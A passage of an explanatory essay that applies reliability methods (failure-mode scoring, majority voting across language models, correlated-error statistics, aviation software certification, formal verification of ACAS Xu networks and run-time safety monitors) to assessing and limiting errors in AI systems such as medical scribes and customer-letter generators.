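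The ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of three ratings has no clear meaning. In addition, a frequency rating of 10 is ten times a rating of 1, but on the medical machine learning scale described earlier, the frequencies they represent differ by a factor of at least 500. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, acknowledges that its ratings are ordinal and its scales strongly non-linear, but keeps the traditional calculation for continuity.

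Partly for this reason, car makers have replaced the product of the ratings with tables that assign a priority to each combination and give severity the most weight. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) describes a similar approach for medicine, in which a rule labels each of the 1,000 possible combinations green, orange or red. A hospital could label every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 red unless its frequency rating was 1. The wrong dose would then be red despite its low score. But a table cannot correct a bad rating, and the hospital still has to justify its cutoffs between green, orange and red.

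Common frequency scales also suit rare mechanical failures better than language model errors. If anything above 5% gets the top rating of 10, the omissions and hallucinations in the Californian pilot both get a 10. They would still get a 10 if the vendor halved both rates, so the scores would not show the improvement. Hospitals that have measured their error rates would do better to use the percentages directly.

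A team also cannot rate failures it has not thought of. *Using Failure Mode, Effect and Criticality Analysis to Improve Safety*, about a Covid vaccination campaign, calls the selection of failure modes "unavoidably subjective" and warns that the scores may not apply in other settings. Gilmore and Rowbottom, in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, checked a list of failure modes for lung radiotherapy against local incident reports, and recommend doing this regularly. For an AI scribe, the hospital would also need to review the list whenever the vendor changed the model. Even a complete list would leave out hazards that arise when every part works as designed, as with the electricity supplier's letter.

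### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Some errors trigger an automatic warning, but the main safeguard against most of them is the clinician who signs the note. *AI Scribes in Health Care* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, among the risks of these tools. One doctor in the Australian trial said, "I know that busy doctors don't check things", and expected colleagues to stop checking once they got used to the scribe.

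In the Californian pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unedited. The average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians in Hawaii filed 21.1% of 494 notes without edits.

These figures are only indirect evidence, because a clinician may read a draft carefully and find nothing to change. The Californian physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. Heavy editing does not prove careful checking either. The ear, nose and throat specialists in that pilot changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes but reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they rated, so they were presumably changing the style or adding details.

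Clinicians also have a reason to keep their checks short, since hospitals buy AI scribes to save time. In Hawaii, clinicians who used the scribe for most of their notes spent 5.6 minutes on notes per appointment, down from 7.1, although the notes became 7% longer. An extra 90 seconds of checking would have cancelled the saving. Another Australian doctor said that checking a note could take as long as writing it, and admitted to trusting the draft when they couldn't remember the whole consultation.

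A direct test would insert known errors into drafts and count how many the clinicians corrected. None of these three trials did this, and the result could change the estimated risk by much. Suppose 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Californian pilot. If physicians caught 95% of these errors, about 20 of the 7,545 signed notes would still contain one. If they caught 70%, about 120 would, and serious errors would deserve the worst detectability rating because more than a fifth would go unnoticed.

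Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, since a change could be an early sign that they are checking less carefully. A hospital could plot this share on a control chart, but the share would also rise if the model improved.

Software can check the drafts as well. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a "jury" of language models that judges whether a summary contains the facts it should, and reports that the jury's verdicts reliably matched physicians' verdicts. Such a jury could find omissions that a clinician has no reason to notice. It could also check every draft, including those a clinician would have signed without reading, but it may miss errors that all its models tend to make.

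## Redundancy and voting from aerospace computing, applied to hallucination

A jury of language models, such as the one that checks medical summaries, is a form of redundancy. Aerospace engineers use the same idea in flight computers. Three computers receive the same readings and do the same calculation, and a simple device called a voter passes on the result that at least two produce. If radiation corrupts a number in one computer, the other two outvote it. The method works as long as two computers rarely fail at the same time.

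To apply this to hallucination, a developer asks several models the same question, or one model several times, and takes the most common answer. Suppose each of n answers is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, so that one wrong answer makes another no more likely. If n is odd, the chance of a wrong majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

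where k is the number of wrong answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For five answers, each wrong 5% of the time, this gives

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

The majority is wrong about 1,160 times in a million, compared with 50,000 times for a single answer. With 13 answers, the majority is wrong about once in a million.

### A claim of 3.4 defects per million

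Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for the software vendor Lyzr, built a system around this formula in *The Six Sigma Agent*. The system breaks a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small tasks and collects five answers to each from inexpensive models. It groups answers with similar meanings, chooses the largest group, and collects up to 13 answers if the vote is close. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million tasks.

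The figure comes from Six Sigma, a quality method that Motorola developed in the 1980s. If the diameters of a factory's shafts follow a bell curve and the tolerance limits are six standard deviations from the average, only about two shafts in a billion fall outside the limits. But Six Sigma assumes that the average drifts over time by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which leaves 4.5 between the average and the nearer limit. The tail of a bell curve beyond 4.5 standard deviations contains 3.4 cases per million. Patel and colleagues describe the standard as defects beyond six standard deviations and do not mention the drift. They adopt the target, but the reasoning behind it does not apply to answers that are simply right or wrong, because such answers have no measurement whose average could drift.

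The reported rate also appears to be calculated rather than measured. The paper does not report how many tasks the researchers tested, and its appendix derives the error rates from the majority formula. The researchers would have needed about 880,000 error-free tasks to show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the rate was no higher than 3.4 per million. The appendix also gives 3.4 per million as the formula's result for 13 voters, but the correct result is about 1 per million.

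The 13-voter formula also doesn't describe the system, which by default accepts an answer once four of the first five voters agree. Under the same assumptions, at least four of five voters are wrong about 30 times in a million. If their wrong answers match, the system accepts that answer without querying the other eight voters.

Voting depends on the errors being independent. Patel and colleagues justify this assumption by their use of random sampling and different models, but their own results cast doubt on it. Voters disagreed enough to trigger extra answers in about 11% of tasks. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two or three of the five would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have come from ambiguous tasks, but errors probably also clustered on the difficult ones. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias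 that all the models share.

### A million moves without an error

Voting has had one striking success, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When researchers had earlier asked single models for the whole list of moves, the success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

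Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replied with one move and the new position, which went into the next prompt. The system, called MAKER, discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER then collected votes until one answer led every other by k votes.

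To estimate how large k must be, assume there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99% accuracy with k = 3, the wrong answer wins about (1/99)³ of the time, or 1.03 times in a million. The whole puzzle then averages 1.08 wrong moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about e^(−1.08), or 34%. With k = 4, wrong moves become 99 times rarer and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%, but each move needs about one extra vote.

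The model's accuracy on this task was above 99%, so Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and MAKER completed every move correctly. One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and made the same illegal move. MAKER counted these as different answers only because they listed the disks on that peg in a different order. If the answers had matched, the wrong move would have been a stronger candidate.

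Discarding suspicious answers helped most with shared errors like this one. When the researchers instead repaired badly formatted answers and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each step therefore has exactly one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match. The model needs only the current position and the previous move, and it usually answers correctly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and that they tested only whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one.

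The electricity supplier's letters have none of these advantages. Five correct letters would all use different words, so the voter would have to determine which ones mean the same thing. Patel and colleagues do this by converting each answer into a list of numbers and grouping answers with similar lists. Two letters that differed only in the year a registration expires might well be grouped together.

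### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Three identical flight computers offer little protection against a mistake in their software, because all three run the same code. In the 1970s and 1980s some computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the results. They expected the teams' mistakes to be independent.

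Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

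Twenty-seven programs passed, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 results per input. They compared these with the results of another program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But the programs often failed together. On some inputs, eight of the 27 were wrong. If the programs had failed independently, each at the average rate of 0.0007, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

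Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500 times.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's methods. They argued that students had written the programs by a casual process, that 200 tests were far too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

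Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, as the students had already tested their own work. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because a voter compares results. Many of the shared failures in their experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs that affected the same inputs.

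Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one their critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. The critics may still be right that a better process reduces shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment that had shown it.

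The most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are difficult for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the students gave very similar answers.

### Language models share their mistakes

Language models have more in common than the students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text and often use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

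Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But a vote fails whether the models share a false belief or are misled by the same tempting option. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less independence than expected. Shared errors also affect models used as judges. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

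*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

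The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a law firm that did not know which model was best, but a firm that had tested them could use Gemini alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes can't identify which one. Some of the hardest questions concerned a document the researchers had not supplied, or a court ruling issued after the models' training, and adding more models to the vote would not have provided the missing information.

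Asking one model repeatedly is also limited because voting favors the model's most common answer, whether or not it is true. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found almost no gain from this kind of voting in 13 open-weight models. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 34.3% with one answer and 34.1% with a vote of five. Yet for 54.4% of the problems, at least one of 30 answers was right. The models were small and most answered before reasoning, so larger models that reason first may benefit more from voting. When the models could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič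 attribute much of that gain to the chance to reason before answering, because one partner helped as much as 29.

### Common-cause failure in numbers

Reliability engineers deal with shared failures by splitting each part's failure rate in two. A fraction β of failures strike every part at once, and the rest are independent. For voters with error rate p, the error rate of the vote is then approximately

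βp + M(n, (1 − β)p)

where M is the majority formula. More voters reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table shows errors per million when p is 5%.

| Voters | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 7,250 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 5,900 |
| 13 | 1 | 5,000 |

If a tenth of the errors are shared, about 5,000 errors per million remain no matter how many models vote. Going from five voters to 13 would more than double the cost and remove only 900 errors per million.

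Patel and colleagues give a similar formula. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. By their formula, that correlation leaves about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the rate they claim. They nevertheless say that 11 voters could reach 3.4 errors per million with a correlation as high as 0.99. By the majority formula, 11 voters would miss that target even with no correlation, leaving about six errors per million.

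A tenth may well be too low for language models. In the experiment with 27 programs, votes of three failed about 6% as often as single programs. On the Colombian law questions, the vote was wrong 62% as often as the average model. Those questions were difficult, and models may share fewer errors on routine tasks, but a developer would have to measure this for each use. A developer who knows the right answers can do this easily by counting how often two models are wrong on the same question and comparing the result with the product of their separate error rates.

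### Stopping when the votes split

A voting system can also be designed to give no answer when its programs disagree. Two programs can't produce a majority, but a disagreement between them shows that something is wrong. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed.

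Suppose a company accepts an answer only if at least four of five models agree, and otherwise passes the question to a member of staff. If each model has an independent error rate of 5%, wrong answers fall from 1,160 per million under a simple majority vote to at most 30, and staff receive about 2.3% of the questions. This is worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. Shared errors still get through because the models agree on them. If a tenth of the errors are shared, about 5,000 wrong answers per million reach customers without warning.

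This kind of check therefore catches hallucinations that vary better than ones that repeat. If a model gives a different birthday each time, as in the test by Kalai and colleagues, a voter would detect the disagreement and could withhold an answer. But if many web pages repeat the same false date, a model may give that date every time, and other models may give it too.

Refusing to answer is only useful if there is a safe alternative. One of Avizienis's former students argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if its programs make similar errors, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which a majority failed. Knight and Leveson replied that, if giving no result counted as success, a program that aborted every time would be perfectly reliable. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft's main flight controls have to keep working. For the electricity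 supplier's letters, the tool can pass questions to a clerk, but only as many as the clerk has time to handle.

Models also need a reason to admit uncertainty, which most benchmarks do not give them. Under the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues favour, the test states a confidence threshold t, gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect a score of

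p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 95% confidence gains half a point on average by answering, but one with 80% confidence loses a point on average and would score higher by abstaining.

The threshold should reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A quiz app might set it at 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, while a hospital might set it at 0.99, where a wrong answer loses 99. The rule also assumes that the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. An answer's share of the vote is a poor substitute for that estimate when models share errors, since 15 models can all give the same wrong answer.

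### Checking against a source

When a trustworthy source exists, checking the answer against it is usually better than voting. The electricity supplier could ask five models when the Portuguese-speaking customer's registration expires, but if all five read the outdated policy page, they will give the wrong year. One lookup in the supplier's register of protected households would give the right date. The lookup costs less than generating four extra answers and does not depend on anything the models learned in training.

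If a check caught nine in ten errors, whether or not voters shared them, a single answer with a 5% error rate would leave 5,000 errors per million. Voting without the check would leave as many, even with unlimited voters, if a tenth of their errors were shared. Applying the check after such a vote would leave about 500 per million.

The same applies to medical notes. If an AI scribe records an allergy, the hospital can check it directly by searching the transcript of the consultation. Comparing two drafts of the note could also reveal an invented allergy, but less directly: a scribe that invents allergies in a small share of its notes might not repeat the error in a second draft.

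A source check can also fail, because the source may be wrong, as the Portuguese page was, or the model may misread it. Manrique and colleagues recommend grounding legal answers in authoritative sources, but they cite an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools that searched such sources still answered incorrectly 17–33% of the time. Software can easily confirm that a cited law exists, but confirming that the law supports the argument is much harder.

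A mathematics problem may have no published answer to look up, but someone can check the steps in its solution. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the point where the models' reasoning diverges and asks another model which branch has better support. Across four benchmarks, the system was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. The models were small, and the judging model had trained on problems with known answers, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

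Voting remains useful when a task has one right answer, there is no source to consult, and errors vary from one attempt to the next, as when reading a blurred number from a scanned form. Before paying for more voters, a developer can test the models on a few hundred such forms with known answers to see how often they misread the same digit in the same way.

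## Aircraft certification, applied to trained models

Regulators expect far more evidence about software that helps fly an aircraft than the few hundred test forms that may be enough to choose a model for reading invoices. Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that each system on board is acceptably safe, a process called certification. For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept.

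Safety engineers judge the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. This determines the software's assurance level, and therefore how much work certification takes.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
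| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Every line of code |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | No set amount of code |
| E | None | Nothing, as the standard's objectives do not apply |

Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer should be able to go from that requirement to the relevant lines of code and test results, and from any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers have missed a test, forgotten to write down a requirement, or included code that the aircraft does not need.

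The stricter kinds of coverage catch more mistakes. Suppose the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", so that the alarm sounds if the aircraft is low or the gear is up. The program still correctly sounds the alarm in a test with the aircraft low and the gear up, and stays silent in a test with the aircraft high and the gear down. These two tests satisfy Level B but miss the mistake. Level A also requires tests in which only one condition changes. When the aircraft is low with its gear down, the faulty program sounds the alarm, and the developer finds the error.

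### Why code coverage reveals little about a neural network

A single unit in a neural network might calculate

max(0, 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.1)

where a and b are its inputs. The code multiplies, adds, and replaces any negative result with zero. If a and b are both 0, the result is 0.1. If a is 0 and b is 1, the sum is −0.4, so the result is 0. These two tests run every line of code and both outcomes of its only decision. But if someone changed the weight 0.8 to −0.8, which reverses the effect of a, both tests would give the same results as before and the coverage would still be complete.

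A large network runs the same few lines of code for every unit, so a handful of test inputs can cover all its code even if its weights are random and it has learned nothing. Tracing also fails, because an engineer can trace the requirement "find the runway" to a whole network but not to one of its weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, identifies this gap in current certification: people cannot directly understand a trained model's design or trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

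The training data specifies most of a trained model's required behaviour. As the National Academies committee points out, developers can never collect data for every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. They have to assume that an input between two training examples should get an answer between the two labels, but some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way.

### Learning assurance

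The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed filling this gap with learning assurance. This is evidence that a model's data, training and testing were controlled well enough to trust the model in its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample of data would perform adequately on data it had never seen.

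EASA's 2024 concept paper adds steps for data and training to the usual stages of aircraft development. These steps would apply, for example, to a camera system that finds the runway as a small aircraft comes in to land.

The company begins with the operational design domain. It might specify paved runways in daylight, without snow, at distances of 300 metres to 5 kilometres, with at least 5 kilometres' visibility. Designers of self-driving cars were already using such domains by 2023, when Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues published what they describe as the first rigorous account of them for aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*.

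The company derives requirements for its data from the domain. These include the camera's resolution, the accuracy of the labels that mark each runway's corners, and the number of images for each set of conditions. Five bands of lighting, four of visibility, three runway surfaces, five distances and four runway widths make 1,200 combinations. At 100 images each, the company needs 120,000 images.

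The company then checks that the data are complete and representative. Complete data include enough examples of every combination of conditions. Representative data contain those combinations in the proportions that pilots will encounter. One dataset may not be both. If a combination occurs in one approach in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 approaches has about a 37% chance of missing it. The company can collect extra examples of rare conditions and correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate, as medical researchers do when they over-sample a minority.

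A large number of images can also make a dataset seem more varied than it is. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 1,800 in a one-minute approach, so 120,000 images could come from only 67 approaches, perhaps all at a few airports. And counting combinations of listed conditions would not reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as a solar farm that looks like a runway from the air.

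During training, the company records the versions of its data and software, the settings it tried and its reasons for choosing the final model. It keeps the test images separate from the training data and preferably takes them from airports that do not appear in that data. It then tests the trained model for accuracy across the domain and for stability, meaning that a small change in an image, such as a little glare, should not move the predicted runway position far.

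Finally, the company repeats the verification on the computer that will be used in the aircraft. Developers usually train models on large machines and then simplify them to fit smaller ones. If they store weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers, only 256 values are available, about 0.008 apart, so nearly every weight changes slightly. The smaller computer must also finish each calculation in time, because even a correct runway position is of little use to the pilot if it arrives two seconds late.

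*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA states what a company must show but not which tools or processes to use. This leaves room for new methods, but companies are unsure how much evidence is enough. EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for "concrete means of compliance".

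### Where the rules stand

None of this is yet binding for machine learning in aircraft. EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that works with them under their supervision (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In November 2025 it proposed general standards for Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation.

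In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Concept papers are guidance that EASA uses to prepare later rules.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE's first round of voting ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The two bodies then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

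The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any use in which a failure could be worse than "major", the category that corresponds to Level C. A developer could therefore use the standard for some kinds of pilot assistance, but not for a model whose failure could by itself destroy an airliner.

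The Air Current reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its first AI roadmap in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's, and that the document favours gradual adoption and treats AI as a tool rather than a person. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates models that stop learning before use from those that continue to learn. It contains no timetable, whereas EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the FAA acknowledged aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI.

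### What engineers proved about ACAS Xu

For very small networks, engineers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof. The best-known example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. For the original design, engineers divided possible encounters with another aircraft into a fine grid, and a computer calculated the best advice for each point in advance, producing an enormous table. The five options were to carry on, or to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

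The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. These needed less than three megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. That network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and both aircraft's speeds, then scores each of the five options.

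In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that can prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 hidden units like the one above, and each unit either passes on a positive sum or gives zero. If the program fixes which units give zero, the rest of the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. There are 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, so Reluplex cannot try them all. It uses the limits on the inputs to rule out most patterns, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It then searches for an input that breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the rule is proved.

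Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise an aircraft to carry on when another is directly ahead and flying towards it, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Testing could have checked only some of the points in that range. Another rule applied when the aircraft were far apart in height and the system had already advised a weak left turn. A network was then supposed to repeat that advice or tell the aircraft to carry on, but the researchers found an input for which it did neither. For a few other rules, the program ran out of time.

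Each proof covered a single piece of advice from one network, so the proofs did not show that an aircraft using the networks would avoid every collision. A real encounter involves a series of decisions, inaccurate sensors, another pilot's reactions and switches between networks. The proofs also did not show that the networks matched the table everywhere. Researchers at Airbus and elsewhere later designed a system that kept parts of the original table to use wherever they could not prove that the networks were safe.

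The National Academies committee reports that formal proofs do not scale to large networks, and ACAS Xu's 300 units are few compared with a language model's billions of weights. Proofs also need an exact rule. "Another aircraft directly ahead" can be defined as a range of distances and angles, but nobody knows how to define "a picture that contains a car" as a range of pixel values, and "a letter that misleads the customer" is even harder to define. Even for aircraft, a US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence.

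### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests, and rare failures need very long ones. If a system has a probability p of failing in each hour, independently of other hours, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives

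n ≈ 3/p

The target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is one in a billion hours. Testing software against that target would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. If engineers changed the software, or if it failed once, they would have to start again or extend the test.

Simulators can run many flights at once, but simulated hours count only if the simulator includes the conditions that cause real failures. DO-178C relies on evidence that developers worked carefully and checked everything, and does not require them to measure software failure rates. Nobody can show by measurement that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, so certification depends partly on decades of experience with conventional code. Trained models do not yet have such a record.

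The same formula applies to language models. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a severe error, the electricity supplier would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none. At five minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half for a full-time clerk. A model that made severe errors at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of passing. If the supplier allowed one severe error, it would have to check about 47,000 answers for the same confidence.

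The tested answers would also have to resemble those the supplier expects to send. Testing thirty thousand English letters about ordinary bills would show little about Portuguese letters on medical equipment. A system that passed could still cause frequent harm. If the supplier sent a million letters a year, a severe error rate just below one in 10,000 would mean nearly 100 severe errors a year.

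### A simple monitor for a complex system

Run-time assurance avoids some of these problems by limiting the harm that an untrusted part can do. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A simple monitor checks whether the system is about to leave safe limits and, if so, switches control to a simple backup. Engineers can verify the monitor and backup by conventional methods, even if they cannot verify the complex controller.

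Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone that must not cross an airport's boundary, and a monitor takes over to stop the drone if it gets too close. The drone flies at 20 metres a second and can slow down by 2 metres a second every second, so it needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, and its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor must take over when the drone is 120 metres from the boundary and flying towards it. Engineers can calculate this distance without knowing why the network steered the drone that way.

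Some F-16 fighters use a similar system to protect their pilots. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then gives control back. Here the complex part is a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

The method needs a limit that the monitor can measure, enough time to act, and a safe backup. A drone can usually stop and hover, but an airliner cannot. The monitor also needs reliable information. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that should drive itself only in good weather on motorways. If the monitor relies on a trained vision model to detect fog, it can make mistakes as well.

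A conventional program can sometimes monitor a language model. In the earlier examples, one program checks a date against the supplier's register, with a clerk as the backup, and another checks a dose against a safe range, with a doctor as the backup. If an AI agent issues refunds, a program could block any refund above £50 until an employee approves it. All these programs check a number or an action, and a developer can test them thoroughly.

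Free text is much harder to monitor. A letter can contain the right date but wrongly imply that the customer doesn't need to renew, and no simple program can reliably detect this. A second language model might, but it is as difficult to verify as the first and may share its errors. The supplier could instead let the model choose from paragraphs that staff have approved, and have ordinary software fill in the dates. This would make the letters safer but less useful to a customer with an unusual question.

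### Bounded domains and changing models

A general-purpose model has no natural operational design domain, because people can ask it about anything. Even in a limited application, customers may write about a dispute with a neighbour or a death in the family. The National Academies committee calls such settings "open worlds", in which a system will encounter new things even within its stated domain. The system would have to detect this novelty, but existing methods for doing so are imperfect. These methods compare a new input with what the model has learned to represent, and may miss a difference in a feature that did not vary in the training data.

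A reasonable reply is to certify each application rather than the model. The letter tool's domain could be letters in two languages about bills, meter readings and registration, with everything else sent to a clerk. This domain is narrower than what the underlying model can handle, but it gives the supplier something to test. Certifying applications does not help the company that sells the general model, because that company cannot know how all its customers will use it.

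The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable even in a narrow role, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

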